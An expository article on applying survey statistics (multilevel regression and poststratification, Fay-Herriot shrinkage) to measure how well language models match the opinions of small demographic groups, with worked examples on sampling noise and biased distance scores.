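# Estimating How Well AI Models Represent Small Groups with Polling Methods

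## What is measured, and why small groups are hard to measure

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) and small-area estimation are statistical methods for estimating what people think in groups that a survey has barely reached. Pollsters use them, for instance, to estimate opinion in a single state from a national poll. Developers of AI models face a similar problem when they want to know whether a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gives answers that fit the views and preferences of the different groups who use it. To find out, they use raters (called "annotators" in some papers), who judge the model's answers or answer the same questions as the model. There are often enough raters to describe the public as a whole, but far too few to describe most of the groups within it.

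In an evaluation with 2,000 raters, the developer might record each rater's age in four bands, gender in two categories, ethnicity in five, education in four levels and party in three. This gives 480 possible combinations, which pollsters call cells. One cell might be Hispanic women aged 18 to 34 who have a degree and vote Democratic. The average cell contains about four raters, and many contain fewer because people cluster in the common combinations.

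Subgroups in real datasets shrink just as fast. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produced just 32 subgroups, and eight of them had fewer than ten patients. Good opinion surveys have the same problem. One round of the American Trends Panel, a large US survey panel run by the Pew Research Center, includes roughly thirty Black Republicans, according to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026).

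### Three meanings of "representation"

Researchers use the word "representation" for at least three quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest measure is a match rate. Raters and the model answer the same question, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and a group's match rate is the share of its raters who agree with the model. If 12 of a group's 20 raters agree, the match rate is 60%. This is a direct estimate, meaning that it uses only the group's own respondents. Herlihy and colleagues describe it as the standard approach to evaluating a system group by group. It is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples. But its variance is inversely proportional to the number of raters in the group, so it is large for small groups.

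A distributional distance compares the full distribution of a group's answers with the model's. If 60% of a group labels a reply harmful, and the model labels it harmful in 90% of repeated runs, the two distributions differ by 30 percentage points.

A preference rate is how often a group picks a model's answer when raters see answers from two models and choose the one they like better. The models do not have to take a position, and a group may prefer one for its tone or clarity, regardless of the opinions in its answers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation of 28 models that used such preferences and recruited 23,404 participants across 22 demographic strata.

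Match rate and distance can rank models differently. Suppose again that 60% of a group thinks a reply is harmful. A model that always answers "harmful" matches 60% of the raters, but its distribution is 40 points away from the group's. A model that answers "harmful" at random 60% of the time has a distance of zero, but on average it matches only 52% of the raters (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Someone building a content filter probably cares more about the match rate, while someone who wants a model to reflect how opinion divides needs the distance. Both can serve as an agreement score, a number for how closely a model's answers match a group's, once the distance is reversed so that higher means closer.

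Any such score also needs a stated population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment, the effort to make models reflect the variety in human preferences. They recommend that every result name the people whose judgements define success and the sampling frame, the list or pool from which an evaluator can draw respondents. HUMAINE's frame, for example, is people in Britain and the United States who have signed up to Prolific, a website for paid studies. That is a different population from British and American adults. Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Missing the Margins*, found that more than a third of 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups did not define the population to which their findings apply. Of the papers that reached favourable conclusions, 30% had not tested models across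 several demographic categories.

### The OpinionQA score

The practice of scoring models against opinion polls goes back largely to OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls and worked out how each of 60 US demographic groups had answered, using the survey's weights to correct for uneven sampling. They then put the same questions to nine models and read off the probability that each model gave to each answer letter. Their score for a model *m* and a group *G* is

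$$A(m,G) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_m(q),\,D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

Here *Q* is the set of questions, *D* is a distribution of answers to question *q*, and *N* is the number of answer options. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total shift that would turn one distribution into the other, where each shift is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move along the scale. *W* is at most *N* − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

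An invented question with four ordered options shows how the score works.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The running totals for the group are 40, 70 and 90%, and for the model 20, 50 and 80%. The gaps are 20, 20 and 10 points, which add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.5. This means respondents would have to move half a step along the scale, on average, to match the model's answers. Dividing the distance by three and subtracting the result from one gives a score of 0.83 for this question. The full score is the average over all questions.

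Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because survey answers usually have an order. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal", a model that always says "A fair amount" is closer than one that always says "Not at all". Total variation, a common distance equal to the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to match the model, is 100% in both cases. The OpinionQA score is 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second. Refusals have no place in the order, so the researchers compared them separately.

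The nine models are long superseded, but the findings explain why the score caught on. All 60 groups were closer to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. Every model represented people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons poorly. One model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, even though members of every group disagree among themselves. The differences between groups were small in absolute terms. On a 100-point scale, each model's best-matched ideological group scored 2 to 6 points higher than its worst-matched one. Santurkar and colleagues called their measure a probe rather than a benchmark to optimise, because a model that perfectly matched human opinion would also match human prejudice.

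### How measurement has moved on

Later papers still compare models with surveys but report more detail. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OpinionQA and adds a distance that ignores the order of the options, open-ended answers, and 95% intervals from a bootstrap, which recomputes a score on many random resamples of the data. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports the differences in average and spread alongside the overall distance, so a reader can tell a model that leans the wrong way from one that makes a group look too uniform. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the researchers sampled by cell rather than at random, so they weighted each cell back to its share of the population before comparing.

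Researchers have not settled on the best way to get an answer from a model. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating answer-letter probabilities, sampled answers and self-reported percentages as interchangeable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites studies with conflicting findings on the effects of forced choice. In one, models' choices became more random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, effects on cultural alignment, the fit between a model's answers and a culture's values, grew stronger when the models no longer had to choose from a list. A score from multiple-choice questions may therefore not reflect how a model answers in ordinary conversation. Santurkar and colleagues had already listed this as an open question.

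A more basic criticism is that a model can score well for every group while missing what distinguishes them. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts 50% support for two proposals in each of two groups. A standard fairness check finds no disparity, because the predictions are equally wrong for both groups. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured this failure on four questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, with up to 687 demographic cells. They split representation into three parts:

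- accuracy, the average closeness of model and survey within each cell;
- adaptability, whether the model's cells differ from one another as much as the survey's do;
- structure, whether the same pairs of cells are close together or far apart in both.

Across 164 combinations of model, question and way of asking, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure score, a rank correlation, was 0.06. A baseline that ignored demographics and gave every cell the survey's average answer equalled or beat the model's accuracy in 157 of the 164. The baseline had the advantage of using the survey's own average, but its results still show that an accuracy of 0.83 is no evidence that a model has any information about a particular group. The structure score may be low partly because sampling noise in the survey's cells also pulls the correlation towards zero.

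All of these measures take one question at a time, but people's answers are also related across questions. For example, people who support one policy often oppose another. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce such links. They computed the average answer of ten demographic groups to each of about 175 World Values Survey questions, correlated every pair of questions across the groups, and compared the resulting pattern with the patterns from two sets of simulated answers. One set came from a small model instructed to answer as a member of each group. The other came from OpinionGPT, a version of that model further trained on text by members of each group. OpinionGPT was closer to the survey on single questions for eight of the ten groups, but its pattern of links correlated with the human one at only 0.09, against 0.16 for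 the instructed model. The patterns from two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.999, so both methods missed nearly all of the human pattern. The test involved only one small base model, and correlations over ten group averages show how answers vary together across groups rather than across individuals. Still, the results show that the ranking of two methods can reverse when an evaluator looks beyond single questions.

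### What small samples do to the numbers

All the scores above compare a model with human percentages, which are themselves estimates. For a match rate based on *n* raters drawn at random and an observed share *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 20 raters and 60% agreement, the margin is 21 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 39% and 81%. The difference between two such groups has a margin of about 30 points. Uneven survey weights widen the margins further. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that they roughly halve the effective number of respondents on the American Trends Panel.

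With four raters per cell, the direct estimate is close to useless. Suppose the true match rate is 60% in all 480 cells of the opening example. By chance alone, about 12 cells would show no agreement and about 62 would show complete agreement. An evaluator looking for the worst-served groups would pick out those 12, even though the true match rate is the same in every group. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points in every cell would take about 369 raters per cell, or about 177,000 in total. Recruiting that many is rarely practical because each demographic filter sharply shrinks the pool of available people, and *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that cost and collection time rise accordingly.

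Distances have an additional problem. A match rate from a small sample is too high about as often as it is too low, whereas a distance from a small sample tends to be too high. Suppose a group splits exactly evenly on a yes-or-no question and a model also answers yes half the time. The true distance is zero. But a sample of 20 people will seldom split 10 to 10. It may come out 12 to 8 or 7 to 13, and either way the evaluator records a positive distance, because a distance cannot be negative. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give a formula for the distance that a perfect model should expect to score, measured as total variation:

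$$E \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\sum_i \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The sum runs over the answer options, and *p* with subscript *i* is the true share choosing option *i*. Each observed share differs from the true share by a roughly normal error with standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the average absolute error is about 0.8 standard deviations. For 20 people split evenly between two options, the standard deviation is 11 points, so the expected distance is about 9 points. With four equally popular options, the expected distance is 15 points. OpinionQA's scaled Wasserstein distance for that four-option question is about 8 points by the same approximation, which is still more than the 2 to 6 points that separated ideological groups in the original study.

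Averaging over many questions removes most of the random noise but leaves the upward bias, which is present on every question. A bootstrap interval does not remove the bias either, because each resample adds more noise. The bias is also largest for the best models. With 20 respondents from an evenly split group, a model that is truly 20 points away from the group will measure about 20 points away on average, while a perfect model will measure 9 points away, so the measured gap between the two models is about half the true gap.

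Rennard and Xypolopoulos show how this can produce a false finding. They had eight models simulate the survey answers of people with one, two or three stated characteristics. At first the errors looked largest for unusual combinations such as Republican atheists, as earlier research had led people to expect. But unusual combinations have few real respondents. The average distance between simulated and real answers was 0.277 for Republican atheists, and the researchers attribute 0.099 of that to sampling noise. After they corrected for this noise, the errors were no larger for unusual groups than for typical ones. They also split the real respondents in each group into two random halves and measured the distance between the halves. It averaged 0.08 for groups with one characteristic, 0.12 for two and 0.15 for three. This is about twice the noise in comparing a model with the whole group, but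 it gives evaluators a check that needs no formula.

### What evaluators usually do with small groups

Researchers often drop every group below some minimum size. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, for example, leave out cells with fewer than 20 respondents. This removes the noisiest estimates, but also the people about whom least is known. A reader who sees no problem reported for Hispanic women over 80 may not notice that they were left out. A low minimum still leaves noisy estimates. The table of annotator groups in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) omits rare combinations but still includes groups such as Black women aged 23 to 45 from Africa with a high-school education, of whom there were two among the English-language annotators and none among the Spanish-language ones.

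Others merge small groups into a category such as "other", or report results by age, gender and ethnicity separately. Merging gives a more stable estimate, but the people in the merged group may have little in common. Wu and Bodhwani construct an extreme example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A and in the other 20% do, but the model estimates 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The actual and estimated figures for the merged group are both 50%, so the model matches it perfectly despite being off by 60 percentage points for each group.

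The remaining option is to publish the direct estimates as they are. This is at least transparent if group sizes and intervals appear next to the scores, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend. Readers who see only the scores are likely to rank the groups and take the extremes seriously, even though the smallest groups tend to fill both ends of the ranking. The intervals would show that almost any level of agreement is possible for most cells in an evaluation of 2,000 people. More precise estimates require evidence from outside the cell. Pollsters use such evidence to pull a noisy estimate towards the value expected from similar groups (shrinkage), then weight each cell by its share of the population (poststratification).

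## How the estimation methods work

### Poststratification

Poststratification corrects for a sample whose make-up differs from the population's. Suppose that 80% of a group's younger members and 60% of its older members agree with an AI model's answers. If 80% of the raters from this group are young, the raw agreement rate will be about 76% (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60). But if only 30% of the group's members are young, the true rate is 66% (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60). To correct this, the evaluator estimates agreement separately for younger and older raters, then averages the two estimates, weighting each by that age group's share of the group's members.

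With more characteristics, the same calculation runs over all the cells:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Here *θ̂ⱼ* is the estimate for cell *j*, and *Nⱼ* is the number of people in the population who belong to that cell. The formula does not include the number of raters in each cell. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) explains that the method only assumes that the raters within a cell are a random sample of the people in it. A sample can therefore contain far too many young people, as long as the young people who took part resemble those who did not. Statisticians call this condition ignorable selection.

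Weighting changes little when the sample already resembles the population. *Poststratification*, a chapter in the guide to the statistics program Stan, gives the example of a university poll of 490 undergraduates, 112 graduate students and 47 continuing-education students. Support for a proposal is 25%, 40% and 80% in the three groups, or 31.6% overall. Weighting the groups by their actual enrollment of 20,000, 5,000 and 2,000 raises the estimate only to 31.9%, because the poll reached them in nearly the right proportions.

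Weighting can also make an estimate less precise. If the group in the first example has 20 raters, 16 of them young, the weighted estimate gives the four older raters 70% of the weight. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 17 points, compared with 9 for the raw match rate. The raw rate is 10 points too high on average, but its overall error is still smaller, at 14 points compared with 17. With 200 raters in the same proportions, the weighted estimate is clearly better, with an overall error of 5.5 points compared with 10.

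Weighting cannot produce an estimate for a cell with no raters, and such cells are common in an evaluation with 2,000 raters and 480 cells. Gelman points out that a survey can even have more cells than respondents, and that analysts then need multilevel regression to get stable estimates for cells with one respondent or none.

### Shrinkage and the Fay-Herriot model

National statistical offices face the same shortage of data when they publish figures for single cities or districts. *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor* describes unemployment estimates for 140 Canadian cities. In 68 of them, the survey reached fewer than 100 people, and the direct estimates for most of those 68 were too imprecise to publish. Small-area estimation improves such figures by combining each direct estimate with a prediction based on data from all the areas.

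The standard method is the Fay-Herriot model, which Fay and Herriot published in 1979. As *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out, it has two levels. The first describes the survey and the second describes how the areas differ:

$$y_i = \theta_i + e_i,\quad e_i \sim N(0, d_i)$$

$$\theta_i = x_i^{\top}\beta + v_i,\quad v_i \sim N(0, A)$$

For an AI evaluation, *y* is the match rate among the raters from group *i*, and *θ* is the true match rate in the whole group. They differ by a random sampling error with variance *d*, which is large when the group has few raters. A regression predicts each group's true rate from known facts about the group (the *x*), such as its average age or level of education. The true rates vary around these predictions with variance *A*. This is usually called the between-group variance, but it includes only the differences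 that the regression fails to predict.

The best estimate for a group is then a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{direct estimate} + (1-w)\times\text{prediction},\qquad w=\frac{A}{A+d}$$

Suppose 12 of a group's 20 raters agree with the AI model, so the direct estimate is 60%, while the regression predicts 75%. The sampling variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012, which is a standard error of 11 points. If true rates typically lie 5 points from their predictions, the between-group variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The weight on the direct estimate is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.012), or about 0.17. The combined estimate is therefore 0.17 × 60 + 0.83 × 75, or about 72%, which is much closer to the prediction than to the direct estimate.

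The weight depends heavily on the number of raters. With the same observed and predicted rates:

| Raters in the group | Standard error of direct estimate | Weight on direct estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 points | 0.04 | 74% |
| 20 | 11 points | 0.17 | 72% |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.51 | 67% |
| 500 | 2 points | 0.84 | 62% |

With these figures, the prediction has as much weight as 96 raters (0.24 / 0.0025). The estimate is therefore almost entirely prediction for a group with four raters, but mostly reflects the group's own members when there are 500.

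The evaluator has to estimate the between-group variance from the spread of the direct estimates. If the direct estimates for groups of 20 raters differ from their predicted values with a variance of 0.0145, and sampling error accounts for 0.012 of this, the remaining 0.0025 must come from real differences. Fay and Herriot solved an equation based on this idea, according to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), a review of the field. Sometimes sampling error explains the whole spread, so the estimated between-group variance is zero and every group receives its predicted value.

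The method can also shrink estimates too little. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) shows that a few areas with very unusual values can inflate the estimated variance so much that the method hardly shrinks any area. One extreme group would thus leave all the other small groups with their noisy direct estimates. The paper proposes letting a small proportion of areas have a larger variance than the rest.

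### What shrinkage buys and what it costs

If the assumptions hold, shrinkage cuts the typical error for a group of 20 raters from 11 points to 4.5. A direct estimate would need about 116 raters to be as precise. The improvement is an average over many groups, however, and the estimates for some groups get worse.

If a group's true match rate is 60% but the regression predicts 75%, its shrunken estimates would average 72% over repeated samples of 20 raters, so the group would look close to normal. Its direct estimate would be noisy but right on average. For groups of this size, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error as long as the true rate is within about 13 points of the prediction. Only about 1% of groups should be further away if the between-group standard deviation is 5 points, but those are the groups an evaluator is looking for when trying to find people whom an AI model serves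 badly.

The usual intervals do not reveal the problem. The 95% interval around the shrunken estimate extends about 9 points either side, and for the group at 60% it would contain the true value in only about 3% of samples. The 95% coverage holds only on average across groups. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) concludes that intervals centred on shrunken estimates are inappropriate when correct coverage is needed in each area. It proposes an interval that keeps the stated coverage for every area, however poor the prediction. When the prediction is good, this interval is shorter on average than the standard one around a direct estimate.

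Shrinkage also tends to understate the differences between groups. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around their predictions, the standard deviation will be about 12 points for direct estimates from 20 raters per group and about 2 points for the shrunken estimates. *Correcting the bias in the range of a statistic across small areas* describes both the overstated and the understated spread, and recommends constrained methods, which adjust the shrunken estimates so that their spread is realistic. An evaluator who wants to report the gap between the best- and worst-served groups needs this kind of adjustment, because subtracting the lowest shrunken estimate from the highest tends to understate the gap.

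The Fay-Herriot model also has a problem specific to very small groups. It treats each group's sampling variance as known, but in practice the variance is usually estimated from the same few respondents. If four out of four raters agree, the usual formula gives a variance of zero (1 × 0 / 4). The direct estimate then gets a weight of 1 and is not shrunk at all, although it is one of the least reliable figures in the dataset. The same happens if none of the four agrees, so about 74 of the 480 cells in the earlier example would have this problem.

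*Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) reports that the formula gave no variance, or one at or near zero, in 12 of 300 districts. The researchers gave each of these districts an artificial cluster of respondents with the same prevalence as the surrounding region. For even sparser data, *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking* (2022) advises analysts to model the raw counts instead of the direct estimates, as MRP does.

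### How MRP developed

Fay and Herriot estimated income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants. Their combined estimates had smaller errors on average than either the sample figures or the averages for the surrounding counties, and the US Census Bureau adopted the method. The method did not divide the population into demographic cells.

Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, combined this kind of modelling with poststratification. They fitted a multilevel regression to individual answers in US pre-election polls, predicted the answer in each cell, and weighted the cells by their population. Because the regression shares information between cells, they could use many more cells than classical poststratification allows, and therefore much more information about the population.

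The version most political scientists use goes back to Park, Gelman and Bafumi's *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (2004). They estimated opinion in each of the 50 US states from national polls taken before the 1988 and 1992 elections, dividing each state's population into 64 demographic categories, and checked the estimates against the election results. The method beat the models political scientists more commonly used. Park and colleagues expected it to be most useful for measuring state opinion on policy issues, rather than for forecasting elections, because policy opinion usually has no vote to check the estimates against. AI evaluators also lack such a check for most of the groups they study.

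### Why MRP needs a regression

Shrinking each cell's direct estimate towards the overall average and then weighting the cells can undo most of poststratification's correction when the sample is small. *Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2020) gives the formula for this simple method and describes the result as a compromise between the raw average and the fully poststratified one.

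In the earlier example, 80% of the 16 young raters agree, as do about 60% of the four older raters. If cells typically differ from the overall average by 10 points, shrinking both cells towards the raw average of 76% gives 78% for the young and 74% for the old. Weighting these to the population gives 75%, although the true figure is 66%. With 200 raters, the same procedure gives 70%. Weighting cannot correct for having too few older raters if shrinkage has already pulled their estimate close to that of the young.

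A regression can solve this by estimating the effect of age from raters in all the groups. If older people elsewhere in the sample are also much less likely to agree, the regression might predict 80% for the young cell and 62% for the older one. Shrinking the cell estimates towards those predictions and then weighting them gives 67%, even though the group has only four older raters. This works only if age has roughly the same effect in this group as in the others, or if the regression has enough data to detect the difference.

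### The MRP procedure

*Introduction to MRP*, an online textbook chapter, works through an example with a random sample of 5,000 people from a US survey of 60,000. The survey question is whether employers should be able to decline to cover abortion in their insurance plans.

The analyst first chooses characteristics that both the survey and the population data record. The example uses state, age, gender, ethnicity and education, which together define 50 × 6 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 12,000 cells. A table based on the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, gives the number of people in each cell. One cell contains 23,948 white men aged 18 to 29 in Alabama who did not finish high school. Kastellec, Lax and Phillips (2019) warn in *Estimating State Public Opinion With Multi-Level Regression and Poststratification using R* that separate totals for women, graduates and young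 people are not enough, because the analyst needs the number of people with each combination of characteristics.

This requirement limits which characteristics an evaluator can use. The US census does not record party, which is one of the five characteristics in the example with 480 cells. *Introduction to MRP* suggests filling such gaps with another survey. The counts are then estimates too, and intervals that don't include their uncertainty will be too narrow.

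Next, the analyst fits a logistic multilevel regression to the individual answers. In simplified form it is

$$\Pr(y_i = 1)=\text{logit}^{-1}\left(\alpha^{\text{state}}_{s[i]}+\alpha^{\text{age}}_{a[i]}+\alpha^{\text{eth}}_{r[i]}+\alpha^{\text{educ}}_{e[i]}+\beta\,\text{male}_i+\text{interactions}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that person *i* supports the statement. On the right, the person's state, age band, ethnicity, education and gender each add to or subtract from a total on the log-odds scale. The inverse logit function turns this total into a probability between 0 and 1. Near 50%, a shift of 0.4 in the total changes the probability by about 10 percentage points.

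The regression estimates far fewer effects than there are cells. In the example with 480 cells, it has 18 main effects, one for each category of the five characteristics. Each rater helps estimate five of these effects, so even a cell without raters gets a prediction.

The regression is "multilevel" because the effects have priors, which are distributions that describe how large the effects are likely to be:

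$$\alpha^{\text{eth}}_r \sim N(0,\sigma^2_{\text{eth}}),\qquad \alpha^{\text{state}}_s \sim N(\gamma_0+\gamma_{\text{region}[s]}+\gamma_{\text{vote}}\,\text{RepVote}_s,\ \sigma^2_{\text{state}})$$

Age, education and the interactions have priors like the one for ethnicity. These priors produce the shrinkage. *Introduction to MRP* gives the example of a survey with ten Hispanic respondents, none of whom supports the statement. An ordinary logistic regression would estimate that no Hispanic person supports it, because an infinitely negative effect fits the data best. The multilevel regression gives a negative but moderate estimate, because the prior makes an effect so far from those of the other ethnic groups unlikely.

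The standard deviations (the *σ*) serve the same purpose as the between-group variance in the Fay-Herriot model, and the regression estimates them from the data. In the abortion example, the standard deviation for ethnicity was 0.37, equivalent to about 9 percentage points. A characteristic with only a few categories gives little information about its standard deviation, so the analyst's assumptions have more influence. The example therefore treats gender, which has just two categories, as an ordinary predictor. This is a bigger concern in AI evaluations than in state polling, because few of the characteristics that evaluators record have close to 50 categories.

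The prior for states also includes two group-level predictors, the state's region and its Republican vote share in 2016. With these, the regression can shrink each state's estimate towards a better value than the national average. In the example, support was about 4 points higher in states where the Republican share was 10 points higher. The regression can also use region and past vote to predict support in a state with no respondents, such as Wyoming in many small national polls.

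Good predictors also increase shrinkage, because they leave less variation unexplained. Kastellec and colleagues analysed opinion on same-sex marriage among 6,341 respondents. Their regression's state-level predictors were region, share of religious conservatives and the 2004 vote. The remaining standard deviation between states was only 0.04, or about 1 percentage point, so each state's estimate came almost entirely from these predictors and the state's demographics.

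Interactions let the effect of one characteristic depend on another. Without them, the regression predicts the answers of Black women by adding the general effect of being Black to the general effect of being a woman. It cannot show that Black women differ from the AI model in a way that neither Black people nor women do as a whole. *Introduction to MRP* includes interactions of gender with ethnicity, education with age, and education with ethnicity. The regression also shrinks each interaction toward zero, so it departs from the simple sum only where the data support it. If an evaluator finds no special problem in a small intersectional group, the group may have too few raters to detect one.

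After fitting the regression, the analyst predicts the answer in each of the 12,000 cells and averages the predictions, weighting them by population. The average can cover the whole country, one state or any other combination of cells, such as Hispanic graduates in Texas. The national MRP estimate was 43.3%, compared with 43.1% in the raw sample and 43.4% in the full survey of 60,000. The sample was already representative, so there was little to correct. MRP improved the state estimates more, especially in states with few respondents.

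Intervals come from posterior draws, which are sets of values for the effects that are plausible given the data and the priors. Bayesian software produces many draws when it fits the regression, and the example uses 1,000. For each draw, the analyst predicts support in all 12,000 cells and computes the weighted average, which gives 1,000 estimates of support. Their mean is the final estimate, and the range that contains the middle 95% of them is the interval. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that also simulate an answer for every person in the population in every draw. The Stan guide recommends averaging the probabilities instead because this is more efficient.

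Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, explain why the estimates should lose less accuracy than direct ones as samples shrink. With less data, the regression gives less weight to the differences between groups, so sampling error has less effect. But the estimates then depend more on the predictors and less on the group's own answers.

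### Adding prompts and raters to the regression

In an opinion poll, everyone usually answers the same question. An AI evaluation may have 500 prompts, and each rater may judge only ten of the replies. If 2,000 raters do this, the evaluator has 20,000 judgements, or 40 per prompt. But there are 240,000 combinations of cell and prompt, so most have no judgements.

The regression therefore needs effects for prompts as well as people. Suppose that 90% of every group agrees with the AI model's replies to half the prompts, but only 50% agrees with its replies to the other half. A group that happens to see the low-agreement prompts 70% of the time will have a match rate of 62%, while a group that sees them 30% of the time will have a match rate of 78%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from which prompts each group saw. Kastellec and colleagues handle a related problem in polling by adding an effect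 for each poll they combine, which helps to control for differences in question wording.

For a judgement by rater *i* on prompt *q*, a suitable regression is

$$\Pr(y_{iq}=1)=\text{logit}^{-1}\left(\alpha+\text{group effects}_i+u_i+b_q+c_{g[i],q}\right)$$

The group effects are the same as in ordinary MRP. The term *b* is the effect of the prompt, *u* is the effect of the individual rater, and *c* is the interaction between the rater's group and the prompt. The regression estimates the standard deviation of each of these three terms' priors.

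Rater effects are necessary because some people agree with almost everything and others with very little, so ten judgements from one person give less information than ten from different people. If judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.2, 200 judgements from 20 raters carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. A regression that treated all 200 as independent would shrink its estimates too little and give intervals that are too narrow.

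Interactions between group and prompt matter because groups seldom disagree equally about everything. Democrats and Republicans might both agree with 90% of an AI model's replies on cooking and travel, but with 80% and 40% of its replies on politics. A regression without interactions would spread the party difference across all the prompts, understating the gap on politics and showing a false one on cooking. Even with only three party categories, there are 1,500 combinations of party and prompt, with about 13 judgements each, so these estimates need a lot of shrinkage. A topic label on each prompt helps, as a state's past vote does in polling. The regression can estimate how much party matters for political prompts in general and apply that to a political prompt that few Republicans have seen.

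The final score has to average over prompts as well as people, so the evaluator must decide which prompts count and how much. It is safer to compute the probability for every prompt and then take the average than to make one prediction for a prompt with an average effect. Kastellec and colleagues use the second method for their poll effects, setting them all to zero, which is a reasonable shortcut when the polls asked about the same issue. Prompts vary much more, so the shortcut can give the wrong score. If 95% of a group agrees with one reply and 55% with another, the average match rate is 75%, but a prompt halfway between them on the log-odds scale would have a match rate of 83%. Rater effects should be averaged in the same way as prompt effects. For a claim about prompts outside the test set, the evaluator can draw new prompt effects from their estimated distribution, which widens the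 interval.

An evaluator also needs a rule for raters who skip an item or answer "not sure". Kastellec and colleagues advise against dropping people without an opinion, because the census counts used as weights include them. They estimate the shares of "yes" and "no" answers among all respondents, then combine the two to estimate opinion among people who have one. An evaluator could do the same with "agree" and "disagree".

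### Two routes to an agreement score

An evaluator can apply MRP to the raters' agreement with the AI model or to the raters' own answers.

Modelling agreement directly is simpler. Each judgement is a 1 if the rater agrees with the AI model and a 0 otherwise, and the MRP estimate for a group is its match rate. The same approach works for preference rates, where a 1 means the rater chose this model's reply over another's. Direct modelling is the only option when raters judge a long piece of text, because they have not given an answer of their own to compare. However, the results apply to only one version of one AI model. If a new version gives different answers, the evaluator has to score the agreement again and refit the regression. If the raters had judged the old version's text, the evaluator has to recruit new raters.

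Alternatively, the evaluator can model how the group would answer each question, then compare the result with the AI model's answers. The regression now predicts the share of people who choose each option, with an ordered version for scales such as "a great deal" to "not at all". Poststratification combines the cell predictions into a distribution of answers for the group. The evaluator can compare that distribution with any number of AI models, including later ones, without collecting more data. The comparison can use the OpinionQA score, total variation or an expected match rate, which multiplies the group's share for each option by the AI model's share and adds up the results.

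This approach needs a more complex regression, because a question with four options requires three sets of effects instead of one, unless the options have an order that the regression can use. Shrinkage also works differently. When the evaluator models answers, the estimates for a small group move towards the answers of similar people in other groups, so an AI model that matches the general public will tend to look as if it matches the small group too.

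When the score is a distance, it matters whether the evaluator weights the cells before or after computing it. Suppose a group consists of two equal cells, and 30% of one and 70% of the other answer yes. An AI model that answers yes half the time has a distance of zero from the group as a whole, but is 20 points away from each cell. To measure the distance from the group, the evaluator should weight the cells first and then compute the distance. Averaging the cells' distances measures how far the AI model is from the typical cell.

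### Computing a distance from posterior draws

Evaluators should compute a distance separately in each posterior draw and then average the distances. Suppose three draws put a group's share of yes answers at 40%, 50% and 60%, and the AI model answers yes half the time. An evaluator who averages the draws first gets 50% and reports a distance of zero. The distances in the three draws are 10, 0 and 10 points. Their average is about 7 points, and their range shows that the group may well differ from the AI model. A match rate is the same whether evaluators average before or after computing it, because it changes in proportion to the group's shares.

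Noise biases distances upward, and computing the distance in every posterior draw can make this bias larger and does not remove it. For 20 raters from an evenly split group and an AI model that matches the group perfectly, the true distance is zero, but the direct estimate averages about 9 points. Without shrinkage, the posterior draws scatter around the direct estimate about as widely as the direct estimate scatters around the truth, so the average distance across the draws is about 13 points. Because no draw can give a negative distance, a 95% interval that leaves out the lowest 2.5% of draws will almost never include zero, even for a perfect match.

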